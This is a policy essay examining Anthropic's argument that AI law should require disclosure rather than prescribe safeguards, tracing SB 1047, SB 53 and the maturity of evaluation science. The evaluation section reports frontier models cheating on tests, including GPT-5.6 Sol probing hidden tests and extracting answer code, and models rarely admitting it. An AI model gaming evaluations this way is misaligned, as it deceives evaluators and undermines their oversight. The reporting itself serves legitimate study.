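# The immature-science argument for AI disclosure laws over prescribed safeguards

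## Safety frameworks and the kinds of legal duty a state can impose

The immature-science argument holds that while nobody reliably knows which safeguards work for the most capable AI models, the law should require developers to disclose what they do rather than prescribe specific safeguards. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, argued along these lines from 2024 to early 2026, the years in which California wrote the first American law on the safety of such models. In June 2026 the company said that disclosure was no longer enough. Judging the argument requires knowing how AI companies already test and restrain dangerous models, and what kinds of legal duty a state could impose on them.

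### Developers, tests and frameworks

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general AI models, which can write software, discuss virology and draft a contract without separate training for each. California's SB 53 (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) sets a more precise threshold. It covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning, and places heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

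SB 53 is concerned with catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. Information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form, such as in a textbook, does not count, so a tester has to measure how much the model adds to what is already available.

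Tests of this kind, called capability evaluations, check whether a model can do something dangerous. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, sorts them by method. The least demanding method compares a new model's scores on biology questions with those of an older model that the developer already considers safe. A more direct method tests whether the model can supply a skill, such as laboratory technique, whose absence stops most would-be attackers. The most demanding is a simulation in which novices attempt the core steps of an attack, some with the model and some without. The model's "uplift" is the share of novices who succeed with it minus the share who succeed without it. A developer can start with the least demanding test and stop once a test rules out the danger, though in practice the tests often overlap.

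A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk, such as a filter on the model's answers or security for its weights. The weights are the numerical parameters that make up the trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model.

A safety framework is a written company policy that combines these pieces. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, or RSP. *The case for targeted regulation*, also from Anthropic, describes the RSP's structure as "if-then", meaning that safeguards grow stronger only when models cross thresholds. For example, a company might commit that if a model can significantly help a person with basic technical training make a biological weapon, then it will not release the model without filters and security of a stated strength. The advantage is that a harmless model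 carries no extra burden. But the commitment depends on the science of both testing and safeguards. If the test misses the ability, the safeguard is never applied, and a correct test result doesn't help if the safeguard fails.

*Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written by the evaluation group METR for an imaginary developer, also has headings for the quality of tests, monitoring after release, outside assessors and responsibility for risk inside the company. Real frameworks cover less. Papadatos (2025) scored the frameworks that twelve companies published after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit against 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The low scores partly reflect the criteria, which adapt principles from much older industries such as aviation and nuclear power, but they also show how much the companies'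 own policies leave unspecified. Developers report results for a particular model in its system card, which summarises the tests, what they found and the safeguards applied.

### What a regulator has to know

Lawyers and economists studied the choice between kinds of rule long before AI came up. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, classify rules by the stage of a firm's activity at which they intervene. A regulator can tell firms how to plan, how to act, or what result to reach. They argue that which of these is workable depends on whether the regulator can measure results at a reasonable cost, and on whether firms are similar enough, and their technology stable enough, for one instruction to suit them all. A state can also require disclosure or impose liability after harm.

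One example can illustrate all five. A developer trains a new model and finds, in its own simulation, that novices with the model complete more of the steps towards a biological weapon than novices without it. Nobody is sure how well that result applies to a real attack. The developer also has a filter that stops most but not all dangerous requests.

### Prescriptive rules

A prescriptive rule names the test, safeguard or procedure a developer must use. For example, a rule might require developers to run a specific simulation with at least 100 novices before release and, if uplift exceeds ten percentage points, to pass every answer through a filter covering listed topics (the numbers are invented). To write such a rule sensibly, the regulator must know that the simulation tracks the ability to make a real weapon, that the danger begins at roughly ten points, and that the filter works against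 people trying to get around it.

Prescribed safeguards are easy to enforce because an inspector only has to check whether the company ran the simulation and switched on the filter. A company that skipped either step is in breach even if its model was harmless. Running the required filter also keeps a company in compliance after someone publishes a way to defeat it.

Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue that the knowledge this takes is usually missing for AI. They give the example of a ban on racial variables, which can fail to prevent discrimination because a model can learn the same pattern from zip codes. They accept narrow prescriptions where good practice is plain, such as requiring a chatbot to answer a request for self-harm instructions with details of a crisis line. Much of their case rests on the variety of AI uses, from cars to social media, which applies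 poorly to catastrophic risk, where there are few developers and few dangers to cover. Their point about the pace of change applies better, because a rule tied to one test can become outdated even if every company it covers builds much the same thing.

### Performance standards

A performance standard sets the result a developer must achieve and lets the developer choose how. The law might ban the developer in the example from releasing any model that, with its safeguards running, gives a novice meaningful help towards a biological weapon. The developer could comply by using a better filter, training the model to refuse, or restricting access, so the regulator would no longer have to know which safeguard works.

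A regulator that requires a result has to measure it. An inspector can measure a factory's emissions with an instrument in the chimney, but a rule meant to prevent biological attacks should leave none to count. The regulator must therefore use a proxy, such as the uplift a model gives attackers with its safeguards on. That requires a valid test and a defensible threshold, both of which the prescriptive rule also needed. Coglianese and Crum think that for general-purpose models the outcomes of concern will often be too numerous, too hard to define or practically impossible for an outsider to monitor.

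A legislature can avoid setting the acceptable level of risk by writing "no unreasonable risk", which leaves that decision to the agency or court that applies the phrase. Under either wording, a developer breaches the duty by releasing a model whose remaining risk is too high, however careful the developer was. In the example, the dispute would be over whether a filter that stops most requests is good enough. One of the enforcement options in the Advanced AI Framework that Anthropic (2026) proposed takes this approach, with penalties where an assessment finds a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

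### Management-based rules

Coglianese and Lazer see the strongest case for a management-based rule where a regulator can neither measure results well nor prescribe one method for everyone. Such a rule requires a firm to set up a process for managing risk and, in most versions, to follow it. American food-safety law works this way. A meat processor must identify the hazards at each stage of production, find the points at which it can control them, choose its own limit for each point, monitor the limits, correct failures and keep records. Inspectors do not approve the plan beforehand, but they can read it, take samples, and find the firm in violation if the plan does not meet the legal requirements.

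The regulator therefore needs to know what a competent process looks like, but not what answer it should produce. In the example, the developer would have to treat biological weapons as a hazard, work out how its model could contribute, set a threshold, test against it, choose safeguards, and reassess after release. Leaving the hazard out would be a breach, and so would ignoring the uplift result when the company's own threshold required action. Releasing the model with an imperfect filter might not be a breach if the developer could show how it had reached that decision. The weakness of this kind of duty is that people can disagree about what good management is.

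Coglianese and Lazer also model when a firm would plan and act without a legal penalty. The firm learns the net payoff from carrying out a plan only after it has planned. If it expects the payoff to exceed the cost of planning, and the payoff does turn out to be positive, no law is needed. If the payoff is positive but the firm did not expect it to cover the cost of planning, a penalty for failing to plan is enough. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals relies on this second case. It requires firms to make plans but not to follow them, and about 80% of surveyed facilities still carried out at least some of the projects they had identified, often ones that saved money. A safeguard against biological weapons mostly protects strangers and may annoy paying customers, so its payoff to the firm is quite likely negative, and the regulator then has to penalise failure to act as well as failure to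 plan. Penalising only failure to act would backfire, because firms could escape the penalty by planning less or by hiding what they found.

### Disclosure laws

A disclosure law requires developers to publish their frameworks and test results truthfully, but leaves the content largely to them. In Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), the core duties are to publish a framework and a system card, and not to lie about compliance. Disclosure laws take the least technical knowledge to write of the rules that apply before any harm occurs. The regulator must decide which subjects a developer has to cover and have some way to check whether the developer's statements are true. Checking can require insiders who are free to speak, or independent evaluation by a qualified body with no financial stake in the developer.

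Under a disclosure law, the developer in the example would have to publish its threshold for biological weapons, a summary of the uplift result and an account of its safeguards. It would break the law if it published nothing or falsely reported that the model made no difference to the novices. The law would still allow it to release the model with a filter that lets some dangerous material through, as long as it described the filter honestly.

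SB 53 requires more than disclosure, because a large developer must also "write, implement, comply with" its framework, according to the text in AGORA. If the developer's framework had promised not to release a model with this much uplift behind a filter this weak, the release would expose it to a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's Attorney General can seek. But the law sets no minimum standard for what a framework must promise. Anthropic acknowledged this gap in its early case for regulation, noting that companies could declare very weak practices. Requiring developers to keep their promises may even encourage them to promise less, much as a penalty for not acting on a plan discourages planning.

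### Liability after harm

Under liability, the state specifies nothing in advance and lets injured people sue. In an ordinary negligence claim, they must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure contributed to their injury. Regulators don't need a validated test beforehand, but a court later needs the kind of knowledge such a test would provide to decide what a careful developer would have done about the uplift result and whether the attacker would have succeeded without the model. Published frameworks could help show what reasonable care requires, since courts commonly treat industry practice as evidence of it.

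If nobody misuses the model, the developer owes no damages, even if it never ran a test. The threat of a lawsuit can still make it careful, but that threat has limited force when the harm could exceed everything the company owns. This is the main reason to want pre-harm enforcement, meaning penalties or orders against a developer for inadequate precautions before anyone is hurt. A state can have both, and SB 53 leaves duties and remedies under other laws in place.

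### A short chronology

- **September 2023.** Anthropic adopted the first version of its RSP on the 19th, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the third major version.
- **July 2024.** Anthropic wrote to California legislators asking for changes to SB 1047, a bill that Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) describes as a stricter version of the later SB 53.
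- **August 2024.** After amendments, Anthropic sent Governor Gavin Newsom a second and more favourable letter. The legislature passed the bill before the month was out, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.
- **July 2025.** Anthropic published its transparency proposal on the 7th. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.
- **June 2026.** Anthropic released its Advanced AI Framework, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, called for binding rules modelled on the regulation of aircraft.

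## Anthropic's argument, premise by premise

Anthropic never set out the immature-science argument as a list of premises. It put the argument together over about eighteen months, in two letters on SB 1047, a blog post, a proposal for a disclosure law and an essay by Amodei. Anthropic (2024) made the first full statement on 23 July 2024, in a letter to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Appropriations Committee of the California Assembly. Amodei himself signed the second letter, which Anthropic (2024) sent to Governor Newsom on 21 August, after legislators had adopted many of the company's amendments. With the later texts added, the argument runs like this:

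1. Catastrophic risks from frontier AI are serious and near, and the market will not deal with them unaided.
2. Nobody has yet established which tests and safeguards work, so best practice is still a research question.
3. Officials who prescribed safeguards now would therefore often prescribe the wrong ones.
4. A mistake in a law is harder to correct than a mistake in a company's policy.
5. Wrong rules waste effort, lock in poor practice and discredit later regulation.
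6. A duty to disclose costs little and produces the evidence that better rules would need.
7. So for now the law should require disclosure and leave the content of safety frameworks to developers.

### The danger and the missing best practice

In the July letter, Anthropic granted that AI systems were in most cases not yet capable of catastrophic harm. But it expected them to be soon, and it did not think private companies had enough reason to manage the risk by themselves. A month later, Amodei told Newsom that serious misuse could be possible in "as little as 1-3 years". In October 2024, Anthropic urged governments to act within eighteen months in *The case for targeted regulation*.

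Much of the evidence in the October post was how fast test scores were rising. On the hardest section of GPQA, a widely used set of science questions, the best score the company cited rose from 38.8% in November 2023 to 77.3% in September 2024, compared with 81.2% for human experts. The company conceded that models still gave relatively little help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons beyond what existing software and internet tools provided. The first premise was thus a forecast from a trend, and it was still a forecast in June 2025, when Amodei wrote in a newspaper article, quoted by Fortune (2025), that AI systems could fundamentally change the world "within two years".

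Anthropic relied mainly on its own experience to support the claim that best practice is a research question. It called AI safety a "nascent field" and described in the July letter how its leaders, including Amodei, had spent months drafting and refining the RSP. The first product launch under the policy still revealed many ambiguities. The RSP was less than a year old at the time, and no other company had adopted such a policy before it. The company wrote that frameworks of this kind were "wet clay". This is decent evidence that a developer can try hard to write its own rules and not get them right the first time, but it is one company's account of its own difficulties, in a letter asking for lighter regulation.

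### Why a law's mistakes would be worse than a company's

If nobody knows which safeguards work, a company's guess could be as wrong as an official's, so shared ignorance alone is no reason to leave the choice to companies. Anthropic supplied a reason by also claiming that officials know less than developers do. In the July letter, it objected to SB 1047's proposed Frontier Model Division, a new state agency that would define and enforce standards, partly because its officials would have no firsthand experience of building frontier models. In the August letter, Amodei wrote that AI companies were "better positioned than most other actors" to find out which practices reduce risk.

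Looking back in June 2026, Amodei drew on two older ideas. The first, which he credited to the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that regulators often lack the information to decide complicated trade-offs well. This favours leaving decisions to developers for as long as they know more than the state does. The second is the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that people often cannot anticipate a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. Developers share this ignorance. The dilemma also complicates the case for waiting, because a government that waits until it knows what to do may be less able to do it by then.

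Where the ignorance really is shared, the argument depends mostly on the claim that laws are hard to correct. Five companies with five frameworks will probably make different mistakes, and each can fix its own within weeks. A mistake in a statute affects all of them until the legislature amends it. In a footnote to the June 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that companies can adapt voluntary frameworks but that changing legislation is much harder.

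That holds for statutes, but less well for an agency that can revise its own guidance, and Anthropic's position on this point shifted. In July 2024 it asked legislators to remove the Frontier Model Division from the bill. The only adjustable part it proposed in exchange would have let another state agency raise the computing and cost thresholds, so the law could have covered fewer models over time but never more. Fourteen months later, when Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, it wanted regulators to be able to update rules as the technology changed.

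### What wrong rules would cost

Anthropic identified three harms from getting a rule wrong, including wasted effort and lock-in. In the same footnote, Amodei described a company that gives itself a fixed list of safety requirements, then finds that 95% of its compliance work goes to requirements that hardly matter, while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. He said Anthropic had seen this pattern several times under its own policies, but he gave no measurement to support the 95% figure. In its July letter, Anthropic warned that prescribing too much too soon risked "locking the industry in" to poor practices for the long term.

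The third drawback is political. Amodei told Newsom that one of the worst things that could happen to the field was for people to associate regulating catastrophic risk with burdensome or illogical rules. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he used the term "safety theater" for tests and rules that use up time without making anyone safer. He expected them to cause a backlash and make safety legislation look silly.

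This prediction may be right, but the letters contain no case in which a mistaken safety test turned people against regulation. In July 2024 Anthropic blamed the opposition to SB 1047 largely on provisions it thought inessential to safety. Some of its examples, such as uniform pricing for computing power and AI models, had little to do with catastrophic risk. Such provisions might well discredit a safety law, but a legislature could remove them all and still prescribe a biological-weapons test.

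### What disclosure would cost and yield

Amodei wrote in the August letter that requiring companies to adopt some framework, and to be honest about it, had "very little downside". The main reason is that the leading developers were already doing both. Anthropic wrote in its endorsement of SB 53 that the law would formalise practices the company and many of its competitors already followed. But Amodei said in January 2026 that Anthropic's system cards often run to hundreds of pages, and that preparing them before a release takes effort that could have gone into commercial work.

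If the law requires disclosure, competition can no longer push companies that already publish to stop. Anthropic made this point in its July 2025 proposal, *The need for transparency in Frontier AI*, arguing that a company couldn't withdraw legally required disclosures as models become more powerful. The difficulty of changing a law, which counted against prescribing safeguards, is here a reason to prescribe disclosure. The two positions are consistent provided disclosure is a good idea whichever safeguards turn out to work.

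Disclosure was also supposed to produce evidence. The July 2025 proposal presented it as an interim step that could help policymakers decide whether further regulation was warranted. Amodei added in a January 2026 footnote that the search for evidence had to be honest, so that it could also reveal a lack of danger. How much a regulator learns depends on what developers choose to test and how fully they describe it. A company could comply with a disclosure duty by running two easy tests and reporting them truthfully, and the state would learn very little. Anthropic seems to have recognized this problem, because when it endorsed SB 53 it also asked that developers be required to give more detail about their tests and safeguards.

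### The harder incentives of 2024

The versions of the argument differ most over whether disclosure should stand alone. In July 2024, Anthropic also wanted developers to be liable if their weak frameworks contributed to an actual catastrophe, and it called this liability "the core of the proposal". It did not want the state to prescribe or enforce the content of frameworks. It wanted enforcement before any harm occurred to cover only honesty and transparency, though its detailed amendments made an exception for imminent catastrophic risks.

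The August letter explained more explicitly why disclosure alone was not enough. Amodei wrote that under transparency alone companies could "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face nothing worse than public disapproval. He therefore wanted the law to add "harder incentives", and suggested stronger liability, private regulators with a stake in preventing catastrophes, or the regulation of insurance. He thought the immaturity of the science was a reason both to avoid legislating too prescriptively too early and to push companies into developing the science. He expected SB 1047 to provide that push by letting courts consider the quality of a developer's framework when they assessed liability.

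In August 2024 he judged that the amended bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. The bill still contained mandatory audits and a duty of reasonable care, so he did not take his immature-science argument to rule out binding duties, even ones that a state could enforce by court order before any harm occurred. He had reservations about both the audits and the court orders, but he expected the burdens to be manageable if the state used its powers with restraint.

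In October 2024 Anthropic repeated that "Transparency alone does not guarantee robust policies" and suggested more ways for regulators to make them robust. Regulators could name the threat models, meaning the routes by which a model might lead to catastrophe, that every framework had to address, or they could set standards for the frameworks to meet. They could also compare the companies' frameworks and hold to account any developer that obviously fell short of the best. Anthropic said it was unsure which mechanism was best and insisted only that it be flexible. Most of these suggestions are forms of management-based regulation.

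Anthropic's July 2025 proposal had no equivalent of the previous summer's stronger incentives, which were liability, private regulators and insurance. It still required frameworks to cover some dangers, namely chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms and harms from a misaligned model acting autonomously, but it set no standard for how good a framework had to be.

Politics explains better than science why Anthropic asked for less in 2025 than in 2024. The 2025 proposal described safety practice as being in its early stages and said that agreed standards could take "months to years", but the company had said much the same when it wanted stronger measures, so the science doesn't explain the change. The politics had changed. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, and the US Senate had taken up a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which Amodei opposed in his June article. Axios, which reported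 the proposal, described the Trump administration as focused on AI competition and uninterested in strict rules, and called transparency a light-touch approach. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that disclosure laws and similar measures were "not enough, but they have felt like all that was possible". In the same essay he also gave the scientific reasons for having started with disclosure, so politics need not be the whole explanation.

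The January 2026 essay made the argument openly conditional. Amodei thought there was a decent chance that much more significant action would become necessary. Such action would require stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger, and "enough specificity about the danger" to write rules that might address it. He thought the time for a targeted law on biological weapons might come soon, because companies were learning what a law could reasonably require of them.

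The same essay gives an example that counts against starting with disclosure. Anthropic runs classifiers, separate models that detect and block output about biological weapons, and on some of its models they account for close to 5% of the cost of answering users. Amodei had generally found them highly robust, but no law required companies to keep them, and he worried that competitors would drop theirs to save money. He still recommended transparency requirements first and a more precise law "if and when we reach clearer thresholds of risk".

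### Three kinds of ignorance

The word "immature" covers three separate complaints in these texts, and they call for different remedies.

One premise is that people do not know what form the dangers will take. Amodei gave this as a reason for caution in 2023 and 2024, when it seemed clear to Anthropic that AI might one day help produce biological weapons or misbehave on its own, but the company did not know how either would happen in practice. Some dangers are much better understood than others. In January 2026 he wrote that nobody could be sure whether autonomy risks, in which a model acts destructively of its own accord, would prove serious at all. He was more specific about the biological danger, writing that a model might soon be able to help someone with a science degree but no training in biology produce biological weapons.

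Lists of dangers can also leave out familiar ones. Anthropic had been warning about cyberattacks since 2023, but its own July 2025 proposal left them out of the risks that a framework had to cover. In June 2026, Amodei cited cyberattacks as the clearest sign that the risks had arrived. The omission supports the company's general worry about writing lists into law.

A different complaint is that people do not know which tests and safeguards work. This is what "nascent field" refers to in the July letter. Regulators therefore lack the knowledge they need to write a prescriptive rule. Experiments can supply that knowledge, at least in principle, and so can experience with real incidents, though incidents do much more harm.

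The remaining complaint is that methods go out of date. In July 2025 Anthropic wrote that rigid government standards would be especially counterproductive because evaluation methods "become outdated within months". Two months later Amodei told KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, that the company had worried about SB 1047 because complying with precise tests would be too rigid in such a fast-moving field. Suppose, for example, that a law passed in November 2023 had treated a GPQA score of 60%, an invented threshold, as a warning sign. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came within a point of it by the following June, and OpenAI's o1 was far past it by September, whether or not either model was dangerous.

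Research may never solve this problem. It can produce a better test for the next generation of models, but that test may not work for the generation after. This will continue for as long as AI keeps improving quickly, so a legislature that waits for methods to stop changing will have to wait until that progress slows.

However, questions and scores become outdated much faster than types of test do. A comparison between novices with a model and novices without one will stay meaningful even if the tasks need replacing every year. Obsolescence is therefore a strong objection to a law that names a question set or a passing score, but a much weaker one to a law that requires the comparison and lets somebody else choose the tasks.

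Disclosure helps most when people don't know what form the dangers will take, since published test results and incident reports can show outsiders what is coming. It helps less with finding out which safeguards work, because that takes experiments, and somebody needs a reason to pay for them. It does nothing to keep methods from becoming outdated. A body with the power to replace old tests quickly would address that problem, and it would be as useful now as in ten years.

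### The estimate of two to three years

In the August letter, Amodei said a prescriptive framework could make more sense once best practices were better established, perhaps in "as little as 2-3 years". He pointed to aerospace and cars as mature industries in which such frameworks often work.

Counted from the date of the letter, that means between August 2026 and August 2027. The words "as little as" make this an earliest estimate, and it depends on the science maturing, so reaching August 2026 did not prove him right or wrong. The estimate shows that he had in mind ignorance about what works, which two or three years of research can reduce. If the problem is instead that methods go out of date within months, there is no reason to expect prescriptive rules to be easier to write in 2027 than in 2024. Less than a year after the letter, Anthropic was relying on the argument that methods go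 out of date, and its July 2025 proposal gave no date for prescriptive rules.

The letter also contained an estimate that serious misuse might be possible within one to three years. Together, the two forecasts imply that the danger could arrive as early as August 2025, a year before prescriptive rules would start to make sense even on the most optimistic reading. Stronger liability or private regulators could have provided protection during that year. The July 2025 proposal left only disclosure and whatever protection ordinary liability law already provided.

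### From "no fixed rules" to "disclosure only"

If all six premises are true, they make a good case against a law that specifies a particular simulation, filter or score. They don't by themselves show that the law should require only disclosure, and they didn't quite fit SB 1047, the bill Anthropic first used them against. As Anthropic described it in July 2024, SB 1047 required testing sufficient to give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause a catastrophe, and it required developers to "consider" guidance that state agencies had not yet written. Reasonable assurance is closer to a performance standard than to a prescriptive rule.

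Anthropic answered that the state could sue for large penalties under this vague standard, so the guidance would become prescriptive in practice. That is plausible, since a developer facing such a suit would want to have followed the guidance. But by September 2025, Anthropic was looking back on the bill as one with "prescriptive technical mandates", and Amodei was describing it as one with precise tests. The July letter's closest complaint is that developers would have to describe their own testing procedures in too much detail, which is different from the state choosing the tests.

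The argument supports disclosure alone only if no duty between disclosure and fixed technical rules can work while the science is young. Anthropic's own texts suggest otherwise. In August 2024 Amodei called for "very adaptable regulation" and listed outside auditors, laws that shape incentives without prescribing behaviour, and procedural duties that require a safety process without dictating its content. When Anthropic proposed binding duties in June 2026, it still described the discipline of evaluating and governing AI as "young". Coglianese and Lazer also assume much the same lack of knowledge in their case for management-based rules, which impose a binding duty.

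The conclusion also depends on developers having enough reason to write good frameworks once the public can read them. Anthropic denied this twice in 2024, and the worry about competitors switching off their classifiers is hard to reconcile with this premise, because the public can see that a company has dropped a safeguard and still use its products, particularly if they have become cheaper.

Finally, waiting has to cost less than acting on a guess. Let *q* be the probability that a proposed rule requires the right thing. If it does, it prevents an expected harm *H*, net of the cost of complying. If it does not, it costs *C* in wasted effort, lock-in and backlash. Passing the rule then beats passing nothing when

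*qH* > (1 − *q*)*C*.

If a prescribed safeguard had a one-in-five chance of being right, the harm it would prevent if right would have to be more than four times the harm it would cause if wrong. Immature science lowers *q*, the difficulty of correcting laws raises *C*, and serious, near-term risks raise *H*. A year of disclosure may raise *q* for the next attempt, but the state gives up a year of protection.

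Anthropic does not estimate these quantities in any of its texts, and without some view of them the premises do not settle which kind of law is better. The answer could also depend on the danger. Someone who accepts every premise might want a prescribed safeguard against biological weapons, where the harm is enormous and knowledge is improving, but only disclosure for autonomy risks, whose form is still unclear. If nothing stronger could pass, that would justify requiring only disclosure, with no need for these estimates. But this justification depends on what legislators will accept, so it would no longer hold if they changed their minds, even if the science were still immature.

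## How far the science of testing and safeguards has come

In July 2024, Anthropic called AI safety a nascent field, citing mainly its own difficulty in drafting a policy. Since then, researchers have published laboratory trials, audits of widely used tests and repeated measurements of the same models, so the claim can now be judged against evidence beyond Anthropic's own experience. Most of this work concerns tests rather than safeguards.

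### What a legal pass mark needs

A pass mark is a result that a model must achieve before its developer may release it, such as an uplift below ten percentage points. To set one, a regulator needs a threat model, meaning an account of who would do the harm, by what steps, and where a model would help them. The regulator also needs a valid test, which measures the ability in the threat model rather than a similar one. The result has to be repeatable, so that two competent laboratories would agree on whether the same model passes. Finally, the regulator needs to know how scores relate to real harm, or nobody can justify setting the pass mark at ten points rather than five or thirty.

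A test can have some of these properties without the others. A spelling test gives nearly the same result every time but is a poor guide to whether someone can write a novel. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) uses a similar distinction from measurement theory. It separates the questions of whether a procedure measures the intended property, whether the setting resembles real use, and what conclusions the measurements can support.

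*Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes the science of measuring AI safety as "still relatively immature", with little consensus for researchers to draw on. Companies can still use doubtful scores because they can weigh them against other evidence and change their minds, but a regulator who blocks a release over a score has to defend that score against the developer's lawyers.

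### One model with three scores

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's new flagship model, on software tasks. A time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time.

Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol planted code in its interim submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that stated the expected answer.

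METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours but left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. The confidence interval for that estimate was 13 to 11,400 hours, and the upper end is more than five years of full-time work.

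Suppose a law required extra safeguards for models that measured above 40 hours, a threshold invented for this example. Sol would fall below it by METR's usual count and above it by the other two. It's not obvious which count is right. A model that steals the answer hasn't shown that it can do the task, but marking the attempt as a failure assumes that it couldn't have succeeded honestly. Writing one counting rule into the statute would make the result more repeatable but no more accurate.

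METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. So experts could reach a usable judgement without a number reliable enough to use as a pass mark. But the judgement depended partly on OpenAI's cooperation. OpenAI also had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that rested on non-public information. For this reason, METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

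Cheating affects other evaluators too. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported cheating in every one of its capability evaluations in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. AISI tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic for cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and all five attempted it. When asked afterwards, the models acknowledged less than half the time that what they had done was wrong, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Evaluators therefore have to check how a model reached its answer. METR believes that the wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat, so two laboratories could get different scores from the same model on the same tasks.

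### Tests that wear out

SWE-bench Verified is a set of programming tasks taken from real software projects. After its release in August 2024, it became a standard measure of how well models write software without help, an ability OpenAI tracks under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. Eighteen months later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) advised developers to stop using it. Material from the test had leaked into the data companies used to train their models. OpenAI also audited the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of those had tests that rejected correct solutions.

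OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, and audited it too, in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. Researchers working with AI agents then judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the public tasks. Experienced software engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

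Some of the broken tasks rejected correct programs for lacking details that weren't in the instructions, while others accepted incomplete programs. The best models were passing 80.3% of the tasks. If about 30% of the tasks were broken, those models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, so correcting them wouldn't necessarily raise every model's score.

Scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A benchmark is saturated when most models score near the top, because their scores then no longer show which is better. A legislature that named the best available coding test in the spring of 2026 might well have chosen SWE-Bench Pro, and by the summer the law would have relied on a test that was both faulty and close to saturated. The audits do show some progress in the science. OpenAI notes that current models can inspect benchmarks for faults more deeply and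 on a larger scale than was practical before, so evaluators may now find bad tests sooner.

Scores also depend on how much computing power a tester allows. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 12 frontier models on seven benchmarks, with budgets of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) ten to a thousand times the usual size. Larger budgets raised scores substantially in several fields, including cybersecurity and mathematics, and newer models reached higher scores when the budget was large. A test with a pass mark tied to a modest fixed budget would therefore miss more of what models can do with each new generation.

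This problem is easier to solve than cheating. A regulator can fix the budget or, as McFadyen and colleagues recommend, require developers to report results across a range of budgets. Which budget matters depends on the threat model. They point out that large budgets show what a well-resourced attacker could achieve, while small ones show what almost anyone could.

### Novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe the largest public trial of uplift in biology in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to complete five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched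 off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group each came from.

Four people in the model group completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The model group did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding against 55.3%, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Pooling the tasks after the trial, the researchers estimated that models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with models also tended to get through more steps of a procedure, even when they did not finish. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

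The researchers had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would succeed. The tasks proved much harder than expected. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

A rule that required at least 100 novices and set the danger threshold at ten percentage points of uplift would have accepted this trial. The model would have passed, since the group using it scored 1.4 points below the internet group, but that difference amounts to one person. At the internet group's success rate, the confidence interval for the uplift runs from about minus five to plus eleven points, so even this trial could not quite rule out an uplift of more than ten points.

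The trial is stronger evidence about the link between test scores and harm. The leading models outperformed experts on written biology tests but gave novices at most modest help with lab work. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know what to ask or may not notice wrong answers, and that hands-on skills are hard to learn from text. Someone who set a pass mark from the written tests alone would probably have overestimated the danger of novices using these models.

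The result is no reassurance about current models, because the participants used models from mid-2025 and did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into one project. The researchers caution against using their result as a worst-case estimate. A developer could hardly repeat the trial before every release, since it took almost eight months from first session to publication, as long as frontier models took to improve from 23.3% to 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro.

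### Models that recognise a test

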